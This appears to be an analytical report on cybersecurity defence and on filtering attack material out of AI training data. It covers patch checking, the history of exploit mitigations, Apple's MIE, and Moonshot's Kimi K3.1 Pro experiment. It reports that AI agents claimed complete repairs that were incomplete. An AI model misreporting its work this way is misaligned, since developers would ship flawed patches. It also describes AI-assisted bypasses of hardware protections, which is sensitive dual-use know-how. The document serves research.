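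Being good at exploiting flaws doesn't seem to guarantee that a model can patch them well. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex but made 55 fewer repairs. It successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11 of them.

To count as successful in this test, a repair also only had to stop the known attack. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals between software changes in the nonpublic environments. In each interval, the original exploit had stopped working and they had tried at least one other. Another exploit worked in 92 intervals (18%). Some intervals came from unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so this isn't a failure rate for finished patches.

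In a series of duels, the attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, the attacker could read the patch, and it also won if the repair broke the program. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, they confirmed that a patch had stopped the original exploit before the attacker got around it.

The agents judged their own repairs poorly. In 9 of 12 nonpublic cases in which an agent claimed a complete repair, the repair scored below full marks. A developer who accepted such claims without an outside test would often release an incomplete patch.

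### From one bug to its relatives

Programmers repeat mistakes, so a newly discovered flaw is a good reason to look for others like it. Security researchers call this search variant analysis. The developer at the file-transfer company first describes the mistake in general terms, as text from an outsider reaching an operating system command without a check. The developer then searches the program for every place where it starts a command and traces where the text in that command comes from.

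Suppose the search finds three more places where the program builds a command. The first always uses the same text, and the second inserts a date that the program generates itself, so both are safe. The third inserts a company name that suppliers type into a form. The developer can confirm this flaw by entering a name that makes the server pause, then fix it and the original flaw in one update.

If developers don't check their patches and look for related flaws, attackers can find the flaws they missed. Stone (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, examined 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available) from the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reported that 17 of the 41 zero-days from the full year were variants, or 41%, compared with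 25% in 2020.

Google points out that defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or at catching the attacks that use them, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that patches got worse. The counts also leave out undetected attacks.

Several of the patches had failed in the same way as the one for plexus-utils. In Windows and in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, developers had blocked the route that the PoC took but left the underlying mistake. In Apple's iOS, a patch checked that a size was not too large but did not check that it was not too small. Stone (2022) also describes a flaw in the Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers exploited in 2022. Rerunning the original PoC after every change would probably have caught it in 2016.

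The AI Cyber Challenge offers some evidence that finding related flaws doesn't always require an exploit. The organisers had planted five copies of the same mistake in one long function of the program shadowsocks. Three teams' systems patched copies for which they had no proof, and Zhang and colleagues say some of the systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five at once. But copies in one function are an easy case, and recognising the same mistake in another program, written in a different style, takes a better understanding of why it is dangerous.

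Familiar mistakes are still a problem. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025. Command injection, the invoice server's flaw, was common in companies' web-facing equipment. Ordinary programming guides describe this mistake well enough for a reader to start looking for it.

### Deciding which flaw to repair first

The administrator at the parts company can't install every patch at once. Three public sources can help, and they answer different questions.

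The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage an attack could do. It doesn't measure whether anyone is using the flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw against at least one target in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses records of earlier attacks and facts about each flaw, such as whether exploit code is public. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited already.

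The following list is invented, but such disagreements are common.

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In CISA's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database: an attacker can take over the server | 9.8 | 1% | No |
| Invoice server: a file name can run commands | 8.8 | 35% | Yes |
| Office computers: a user can become an administrator | 7.8 | 4% | Yes |
| Web shop: a visitor can read other people's orders | 7.5 | 80% | No |

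CVSS puts the database first and the web shop last, while EPSS does the opposite. The catalogue puts the invoice server and the office computers ahead of the others but doesn't rank them against each other.

A sensible administrator would probably start with the invoice server, because it can be reached from the internet and attackers are already using the flaw. The web shop would come next. The flaw in the office computers helps only someone who already has access to one. The database could wait if it accepts connections from only a few internal machines, but it would become urgent if an intruder had taken over one of them. To make these decisions, the administrator needs a map of the network and a general idea of how intruders move through it, but not the exploits. EPSS and the catalogue, however, depend on people who study attacks.

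New flaws are harder to rank because they have no scores yet. A software maker may have hundreds of crash reports and want to know which crashes would let an attacker take control. A working exploit proves that a crash does. A failed attempt proves much less, because a better attacker might succeed. Some models in CyberDualEval failed to turn simple crashes into exploits, for example, but that doesn't show the crashes were harmless. A protection that makes flaws harder to exploit may also stop one attempt and not the next. Fixing a flaw often takes less work than settling whether it can be exploited.

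### Fuzzers, tests and proofs in place of exploit skill

These tasks mostly require less attack detail than a working exploit contains.

| Task | Highest level usually needed | What can replace some of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a patch | Reproduction of a flaw | Fuzzers, tests and sometimes proofs |
| Finding related flaws | General concepts for the search, reproduction to confirm a result | Tools that search code, and fuzzers |
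| Ranking published flaws | General concepts | CVSS, EPSS and CISA's catalogue |
| Ranking a new flaw | A working exploit in disputed cases | Repairing the flaw without settling the dispute |

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and detects any crashes. It needs no knowledge of exploits. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the competition's programs, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Shen and colleagues used fuzzers to make the extra crashing inputs that exposed so many bad patches.

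The fuzzer found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Random changes rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or get through several layers of encoding. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues mostly credit to language models that could read the code and work out what input it required.

Fuzzers also need a clear sign that something has gone wrong. A memory error often crashes the program, but a file that lands in the wrong folder doesn't, so somebody has to set up the fuzzer to check where each file ends up. It might well then find the neighbouring folder in the plexus-utils example, though it could take a long time to generate a name that begins exactly the right way.

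Ordinary tests are the best way to find out whether a patch has broken something, the problem that most hurt the leading agents' results in PatchBench. These tests are much less useful for finding new attacks, because they cover only the cases a programmer thought of.

A formal proof for plexus-utils would have to show that every unpacked file ends up inside the chosen folder. The proof would fail for the 2016 check, and the developers would probably learn from the failure that files could end up in a neighbouring folder, without an attacker's help. But they could repeat the original mistake by defining "inside" as "has a path that begins with the same characters as the folder's path". The proof would then succeed and the flaw would remain. Someone with experience of attacks would be more likely to question that definition.

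A model trained without exploit material could therefore do much of this work with good tools, if its training still included bug reports, PoCs and old patches. Removing the PoCs too would be riskier, because checking a patch often means starting with an input that the patch blocks and thinking of another that might still work. P2Patch's attacking agent did this in 41% of runs without seeing the official fix or any published exploit for the flaw. However, it had learned about other attacks in training, and nobody knows how many of the new attacks it would have found without that knowledge.

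## Designing protections against exploitation

Unlike a patch, which removes a known flaw, an exploit mitigation makes even undiscovered flaws harder to exploit, so its designers have to work out what attackers will try next. Most mitigations deal with memory errors, so they matter less for code in memory-safe languages, and neither they nor Rust would have protected the invoice server.

### Canaries and non-executable memory

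When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, the place in the code where it should continue afterwards. This address is in an area of memory called the stack, near the function's own data. Suppose a function sets aside 64 bytes for a name and copies in the input without checking its length. A longer name overwrites the memory beyond those 64 bytes and can replace the return address. In the classic attack, the input contains the attacker's instructions and a new return address that points to them.

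In *StackGuard*, Cowan, Pu and colleagues responded to buffer overflow attacks with the canary, a value placed next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally changes the canary first, so the program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if it has changed. To design this, they had to know that attackers overwrote everything between the buffer and the return address.

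Newsham (1997) objected on the security mailing list Bugtraq that StackGuard protected only the return address, so an attacker could still overwrite other data. Steve Bellovin recalled an early version of Unix that stored a "logged in" flag next to an input buffer, so an overflow could change the flag without touching a return address. Cowan (1997) conceded the point but replied that StackGuard stopped most of the attacks he had been able to get scripts for. Those scripts accurately reflected what attackers were doing in 1997, but they were a poor guide to what attackers would do once programs had canaries.

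Another protection lets each part of memory be writable or executable, but not both, so the processor won't run instructions injected as input. The designers needed to know that most exploits relied on injected code. They also had to expect attackers to use code that was already in memory. The programmer known as Solar Designer, who wrote a Linux patch that made the stack non-executable, also suggested how to get around it by replacing the return address with the address of a function in the standard C library.

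Few people foresaw how much an attacker could do with existing code. In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that attackers could chain together short runs of instructions that each end in a return, a technique called return-oriented programming. A large library contains enough of these fragments to carry out almost any computation. Removing dangerous functions from the library doesn't prevent the attack, because attackers can use pieces of harmless functions.

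### Guessing an address

To reuse a program's code, an attacker has to know where it is, so address randomisation loads the code at an unpredictable place. PaX, an early version for Linux, could vary only 16 bits of a library's 32-bit address, which gave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible positions. Changing the lowest 12 bits would have misaligned the blocks in which computers manage memory, and changing the top 4 would have left too little room for large blocks of memory.

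An attacker who tries 65,536 possible positions one at a time, without repeating any, needs about 32,768 guesses on average. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this attack on the Apache web server after adding a flaw like one found in an Oracle module. The attack took 216 seconds on average, which implies about 152 guesses a second. Each wrong guess crashed only one Apache process, which Apache replaced with another that had the same layout.

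Choosing a new layout after every crash would not have helped much. Each guess would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of success however many had failed before, so the attacker would need 65,536 guesses on average, which would take 432 seconds at the same speed. Adding 16 more bits of randomness would multiply the average time for a fixed layout by 65,536, from 216 seconds to about 164 days. Shacham and colleagues therefore thought moving to 64-bit computers was the most promising solution.

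PaX varied the position of the library by 16 bits and the position of the stack by 24, and traditional attacks needed both positions. At the speed of the Apache experiment, guessing all 40 bits at once would have taken about 115 years, and guessing the two positions separately about 31 hours. But Shacham and colleagues found a way to use addresses that the program itself had left on the stack, so they had to guess only the library's position. A designer who didn't know that exploits could work this way might have done the calculation correctly and still overestimated the protection by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

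PaX also moved each area of memory as a block, so if a second flaw leaked one address in the library, the attacker could work out all the others without guessing.

### Control-flow integrity as a formal property

Designers might avoid such surprises by starting from a security property instead of known exploits. If they can prove that a program keeps the property whatever input it receives, it shouldn't matter which exploit an attacker tries. StackGuard had a narrow property, that nobody may change the return address of a function that is still running. Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, is a more ambitious test of the idea.

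Its designers first draw up a graph *G* of all the moves from one instruction to another that the program should be able to make. The property is then

(*a*, *b*) ∈ *G* for every move from *a* to *b* while the program runs

Abadi and colleagues proved, for a simplified computer, that their checks preserved control-flow integrity even if an attacker could change any data in memory at any time. They assumed that the attacker couldn't change the program's code, run data as code or directly alter the processor's registers. Their definition of control-flow integrity ruled out most of the jumps that return-oriented programming relies on, two years before Shacham published that technique. This is good evidence that a designer can block an attack without having seen it.

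The difficulty was in deciding which moves to allow. Suppose a program contains 10,000 function calls, of which 20 call the same function.

| Rule for returning from that function | Permitted destinations |
|---|---|
| Return to just after any call (coarse control-flow integrity) | 10,000 |
| Return to just after a call to this function (precise graph) | 20 |
| Return to the call that actually happened (shadow stack) | 1 |

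A shadow stack is a protected second copy of a program's return addresses. The program compares the two copies before each return. An earlier tool, StackShield, also kept a second copy. Abadi and colleagues recommended a shadow stack because, when a function can be called from 20 places, a fixed graph doesn't show which call took place. But several early practical versions of control-flow integrity used coarse rules without a shadow stack, either to save time or to work on programs whose source code wasn't available.

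In 2014 two research teams, led by Enes Göktaş and Lucas Davi, built exploits that used only the control transfers allowed by coarse-grained control-flow integrity. Microsoft's Control Flow Guard, introduced the same year, checked indirect calls but not returns. Intel began selling processors with built-in shadow stacks in 2020.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2015 that even when the graph is precise, an attacker can often reach a harmful goal without leaving it, by changing the data that the program uses to choose its path. The old Unix flag is the simplest example. If an overflow sets it to "logged in", the program takes a permitted path to the wrong result. A shadow stack wouldn't detect this either, because the return addresses remain correct.

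The argument for starting from properties therefore works well for the original design but less well for what companies installed. Abadi and colleagues could see from the definition that returns needed extra protection. Engineers who relaxed the rules had to judge how much an attacker could do with the extra moves this allowed, and building exploits was a good way to find out. They also couldn't tell from the definition whether controlling a program's path was enough. Somebody had to realise that attackers could change the data without changing the path.

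### The odds of a matching tag

Memory tagging can protect ordinary data as well as return addresses. The processor gives each block of memory a small secret number, called a tag, and stores the same tag in the pointer the program uses to find the block. If the tags don't match, the processor stops the access. The designers had to know about two common mistakes: writing past the end of a block and using a block after the program has released it.

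Arm's version, published in 2019, has 4-bit tags, so there are 16 possible values. If a program releases a block of memory but keeps an old pointer to it with tag 5, and the system reuses the memory with a randomly chosen tag, the new tag has a 1 in 16 chance of also being 5. The processor therefore misses about one such mistake in 16. An exploit that needed two independent matches would succeed only once in 256 attempts.

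A wrong guess now usually crashes the program and leaves a record, so even with only 16 possibilities, compared with PaX's 65,536, an attacker who needs 16 attempts on average may attract attention long before succeeding. The system can also guarantee that neighbouring blocks have different tags, which stops a simple overflow from one into the next. However, tagging doesn't catch an overflow that stays inside a single block, because the whole block has the same tag, and an attacker who can discover the tags doesn't have to guess.

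### Apple's five years of attacks on its own design

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes how the company built a protection based on memory tags for the iPhone 17 in 2025. The system, MIE, first groups memory by the type of data it holds, which makes it harder for an attacker to put one type of object where the program expects another. Tags then protect small blocks within each group. MIE covers the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes.

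An offensive research team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team began with theoretical attacks, then moved on to simulations and then to attacks on prototype hardware. Apple says the team helped it eliminate whole attack strategies, but doesn't say which of the following weaknesses the team found.

| Weakness | What an attacker could gain | Apple's response |
|---|---|---|
| One of Arm's modes reported wrong tags late | Time to act before the program stopped | Check tags immediately |
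| Arm's original design didn't check access to untagged memory | A way to change a program's global settings | Require the tag of the region from which the access comes |
| Predictable tags | The next tag without guessing | Restart the random number generator often |
| Timing differences | Clues to the secret tags | Keep tags from affecting the processor's advance work, and limit related leaks |

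The last weakness comes from speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by starting on instructions it may not need. The processor discards the results it doesn't need, but the work can leave measurable traces. Apple knew this danger from an earlier protection, pointer authentication, which adds cryptographic signatures to addresses. Timing differences in the first version of pointer authentication could reveal a valid signature. Researchers have also found that tags leak in a similar way on Google's Pixel phones.

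Apple's evaluators then tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against its devices. They substituted new flaws for those that no longer worked, and listed every way to exploit some recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE. Apple reports that they couldn't rebuild any of the chains. Overflows inside a single block could still get past MIE, but Apple called them extremely rare.

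This is a much stronger test than running old exploits unchanged. But Apple was judging its own product, and a better attacker might succeed where its team failed.

### What outside researchers have found

Some independent evidence suggests that the new protections made attacks harder. Elcomsoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's software for extracting data from phones works on older Apple chips but fails on those with MIE. Elcomsoft sells this software, so it has a strong incentive to get around the protection. The new chips may differ in other relevant ways, though.

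In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to take over the macOS kernel on a computer with MIE. Its researchers found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It was "data-only", meaning it changed data without redirecting the program's path, much as Newsham and Bellovin described in 1997.

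Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) later explained in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that one flaw made the kernel treat one type of object as another, and the other revealed leftover contents of the kernel's memory. Apple has fixed both.

iPhones followed in the autumn. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes Calif's takeover of an iPhone 18 Pro, which survived a restart and required getting past pointer authentication and other hardware protections. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* also reports that it bypassed MIE. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, describes a further attack, shown in November, on a phone in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk. The victim had to accept a malicious PDF. According to Calif's Stefan Esser, MIE was active in the app that displayed the file, and the team got around it.

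These attacks show that memory errors can still be exploited despite MIE, but Apple had promised only to make exploits much harder and more expensive. Calif's speed is more worrying. Apple spent five years on MIE, and Calif's small team, using an AI model, got past it on a Mac in about a week. Its members were experts, so this doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal could do the same, but AI may be reducing the difficulty and expense that mitigations are supposed to increase.

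### Design work without exploit material

A model trained without exploits could still do much of the engineering. It could add checks to a compiler, measure how much they slow programs, calculate the odds of guessing a tag and help prove that a design keeps a stated property. Given the rule that a function must return to its caller, it could probably come up with a shadow stack by itself.

A model without attack knowledge would be less reliable at judging whether the rule is sufficient. It might accept the 115-year estimate for PaX, or think that coarse control-flow integrity leaves attackers too little usable code to build an attack. Designers could put published attacks in the model's prompt to help it avoid old mistakes, but evaluating a new mitigation requires inventing attacks that nobody has published.

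Even models with this knowledge have needed human help. Calif says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the Mac flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past MIE took human expertise. A filtered model might therefore have hindered the team's search for flaws more than its work on the hardest part of the exploit. Models may already be starting to need less of this help. Rechsteiner reports that, according to a talk by Calif, an unreleased OpenAI cyber model can help produce, within hours, attacks that need one click or none from the victim.

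Specialist access is a better solution for designing protections than for penetration testing, where every small company may need its own test. A few makers of chips, compilers and operating systems can protect billions of people, even those who don't use an AI model. Those makers would still need a capable model whose training included exploit material.

They would also need critics with the same access. Newsham raised his objection on a public mailing list, Shacham and colleagues worked at Stanford University, and Calif describes itself as a tiny company. OpenAI's Daybreak Red access could include a university laboratory or a small company but would exclude independent researchers. If only manufacturers had access, they would lose help from the kind of people who found many of the weaknesses in earlier designs.

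## What happened when attack material was removed from training

Most of the evidence on particular defensive tasks comes from models whose training data still included attack material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported the effects of removing some of that material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. This experiment is the closest thing to a direct test, but it measured how well the model writes exploits, not how useful it is to defenders.

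### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

According to Moonshot's release post, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model practised tasks from hundreds of fields and earned rewards for good results, a method called reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily during post-training, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it hacking.

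Moonshot traced the ability to security exercises in reinforcement learning and to security text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It removed the security data from both stages, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained the same way but with the security data included.

The test, xdev-bench-hard, uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. Antipov (2026) explains in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice on an isolated machine, then retrieve a hidden string. Maier adds that exploit mitigations were on.

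| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the attack material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But that increase of 9.5 percentage points undid only about a sixth of the 57.2-point improvement over K3.

Allowing three attempts probably makes the difference look smaller. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, these scores would imply single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. That difference would matter to an attacker who gets only one chance before somebody notices, but less to one who can practise on a copy of the program.

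Moonshot hasn't published the test, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. The smallest test that could produce all three percentages has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 19 and 17. The removal would then have made a difference of only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The same percentages from a larger test would be much better evidence.

A more serious limitation is that Moonshot apparently didn't filter K3's original pretraining data again. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro started with a good deal of attack knowledge. Moonshot therefore measured the effect of withholding further attack material from a model that had already learned from a lot of it. This gives some support to Zhuo and colleagues' argument that a model can work out attacks it has never read about, but less than the 81% suggests.

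Moonshot's aim was also modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a model that can still write many exploits isn't a failure, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company also argues that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

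### Defensive scores and outside tests

Moonshot seems to have compared the two versions only on exploits, not on any defensive task. Other organisations have tested the released model's defensive skills, but without the unfiltered version they can't directly measure how the removal affected those skills.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes a Cyber Index that measures how well models find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities. The models work from source code and don't have to write a working exploit. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3 scored 41% on the index and K3.1 Pro scored 64%. On CyberGym-E2E-AA, one of the index's three tests, the score rose from 58% to 95%. That test covers 131 memory errors in open-source C and C++ programs.

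The removal may still have done some harm, because K3.1 Pro had much more training of every kind and an unfiltered version might have improved even more. But a model can't score above 100%, so the removal can't have lowered the score on CyberGym-E2E-AA by more than 5 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that a model can lose some of its security training and still be excellent at finding and repairing memory errors.

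The overall score of 64% is consistent with a much larger loss on the other two tests, which cover other kinds of flaws. The index also didn't cover incident response when it launched in September, so it doesn't measure whether K3.1 Pro can trace an intruder's actions through a company's logs.

Moonshot AI published the weights for K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and they can be downloaded from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Later that month, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from the rival developer Cognition, compared K3.1 Pro with models that Cognition had made by further training Kimi K3. The training for SWE-2.1 included security tasks.

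| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 36.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 91 |
| ExploitGym, intended exploits | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 34.5 |
| CWE-Bench v2 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |

According to NIST, ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3.1 Pro was well behind Opus 5.5 on this test, as Moonshot's release principle requires.

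CWE-Bench v2 appears to be a public test similar to the Cyber Index's test of finding and repairing flaws. K3.1 Pro was 5.3 and 6.6 points behind SWE-2.1 on the two exploit tests but only 2.3 points behind on this one. Removing security data would produce this pattern if it hurt exploit writing more than repair. The evidence is weak, because the two companies' training differed in many other ways and a competitor ran the comparison.

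SWE-2.1 also shows how another developer can give an open-weight model the skill that Moonshot tried to limit. Cognition started from K3 rather than K3.1 Pro, and Antipov points out that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. Most criminals couldn't run reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But if one well-equipped group did so and published the result, anyone could download it.

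K3.1 Pro scored much lower on another outside test. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* gives agents 100 private web and API exercises without source code or hints. K3.1 Pro solved 12, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. The flaws differ in kind from those in Moonshot's test, so missing source code may explain only part of the difference. Still, a company inspecting its own software always has the source code, an advantage that outside attackers often lack.

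### Filtering from the start, in biology and medicine

K3.1 Pro can't show what would happen if a model were trained on no attack material. Two studies described earlier did filter pretraining data, but in other fields, so they are useful only as analogies.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered biology models with unfiltered models that were otherwise the same. They filtered both the main pretraining data and a smaller set used near the end of training. They tried the strict filter and a milder one, in which a classifier checked suspicious documents before any were removed, so that a harmless paper with a few alarming words could stay.

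Researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. Moonshot can't expect the same resistance from K3.1 Pro, because it had probably learned a lot about attacks before the removal began.

The analogy with security is also weaker because O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested facts. A model can work out part of an exploit from a program's source code, whereas it can't infer an obscure fact about a virus from unrelated text. A similar filter for attack material might therefore remove more of what incident responders need, such as facts about a criminal group's habits, than of what attackers need.

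The filtered models could use facts supplied in the prompt, which is more encouraging for work that starts from a clear threat report than for work that starts from a server's raw logs.

Rathi and Radford's study of medicine comes closer to the problem of keeping defensive knowledge while removing attack knowledge. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models while preserving the neighbouring field of biology. They filtered medical tokens either by hiding them from the model or by letting the model read them as context without training it to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

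A developer could treat an incident report the same way, marking the crafted file name and leaving the explanation around it. But medicine and biology are separate subjects that overlap, while attack and defence often share the same string, as in NCC Group's Heartbleed rule.

Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training, has also damaged knowledge that defenders need. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge, together with an unlearning method called RMU. The method disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text and is meant to preserve its processing of other text. It cut one small model's score on hacking questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average on a broad academic test fell by only one point, and its general computer science knowledge survived.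 But it did much worse on introductory computer-security questions, and the researchers acknowledged that the method had removed too much. The academic test covers dozens of subjects, so its average can hide a large loss in the one a defender needs. Unlearning alters a finished model, so filtering attack material out of the training data might do less damage, or a different kind.

### From exploit scores to defensive cost

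The loss in defensive ability could be smaller or larger than the 9.5 points lost in exploit writing. It could be close to zero for tasks that mostly require programming, and the tests in which exploit and repair scores diverged make this plausible for patching. It could also exceed 9.5 points, depending on what Moonshot removed. Maier describes the data as security-related, while Antipov describes material on finding vulnerabilities and on offensive operations. If Maier's broader description is accurate, Moonshot may also have removed detection rules and incident reports, and the exploit test wouldn't measure the effect of removing them.

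Exploit writing also gives a model unusually good feedback. If an exploit fails, the model doesn't get the hidden string and can try something else. With enough attempts, it can make up for things it never learned. A malware analyst who wrongly calls a program harmless gets no error message, and a responder who overlooks a second infected server may not find out for months. Missing knowledge could therefore do more harm in these jobs than in the task Moonshot measured.

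The Hugging Face case also doesn't show how removing attack material from training affects a model, because the hosted models refused the work but may well have known how to do it.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers would need several models that differ only in their training data. One would train on the full data, another on everything except working exploits and step-by-step intrusion instructions, and a third only on documents that contain no attack material. The researchers would replace the removed text with the same amount of ordinary technical writing, so that all the models trained for equally long.

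The filters would have to cover pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning. The researchers could train a fourth model with the same amount of randomly chosen programming text removed, to show how much of any damage came merely from swapping documents. They would also leave out refusal training, or at least count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The models would have to be large enough to do defensive tasks. The smallest models in an earlier test produced no valid Snort rules, so filtering their training data would have made no visible difference. The researchers would also have to confirm with an exploit test that the filters had worked. Otherwise, good defensive scores might only mean that the models still had most of their attack knowledge.

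Each model would then do the same defensive tasks, first from memory and then with the evidence a defender would normally have. All the cases would have to be newer than the training data.

| Task | From memory | With evidence in the prompt | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rules | Write a rule for a named technique | Add recordings of the attack and of harmless traffic | New variants caught, and false alarms |
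| Threat intelligence | Explain how intruders usually get from a mail account to a payment | Add reports and the ATT&CK catalogue | Correct links, and claims without support |
| Malware analysis | List ways a program might detect a sandbox | Add decompiled code and a sandbox recording | Abilities found, and malware called harmless |
| Incident response | Say what to check after a server break-in | Add logs from the whole company | Infected machines found, and clean ones accused |
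| Patch validation | Predict how a common type of repair fails | Add the code, the patch and the original PoC | Bad patches caught, and good ones rejected |
| Exploit mitigations | Criticise a proposed security property | Add the full design and published attacks | Real weaknesses found by each model |

If a filtered model did badly from memory but caught up once it had the evidence, defenders would mainly need good search tools and documents. If it stayed behind, it would lack something the evidence couldn't supply. The researchers could then add a short expert guide to test whether the model needed only a hint or lacked experience.

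They would need far more than 21 cases for each task. Suppose the unfiltered model succeeds 80% of the time and a filtered one 75%. They would then need about 1,100 cases per model, if each model got different cases, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 290 to detect a drop to 70%. Giving every model the same cases would usually reduce these numbers, because some cases are hard for every model.

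In the last stage, the researchers would fine-tune every model, including the unfiltered one, on the same specialist collection of detection rules, investigations and malware lessons, from which experts had removed working exploits. They would increase the amount of material step by step and record how much a filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's original score. This would show whether a security company could restore the lost performance with a small amount of this material or would have to replace much of what the filter had removed.

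After each step, the researchers would repeat the exploit test. If defensive training restored most of the exploit skill, the two kinds of knowledge would be hard to separate in practice, and a filtered model retrained by defenders would need nearly the same precautions as an unfiltered one. If defensive scores recovered while exploit scores stayed low, a developer could release a filtered model to everyone and let specialists add the knowledge they need.

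Training several large models from scratch would be expensive, but Moonshot has already run a smaller version of the experiment. If it has kept the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, it could test both versions on the tasks in the table without training anything new. The comparison would show whether the data whose removal lowered the model's exploit-writing score by 9.5 points had also helped it read logs, take malware apart and catch bad patches. It wouldn't show the effect of a complete filter, because both versions would still have K3's pretraining.
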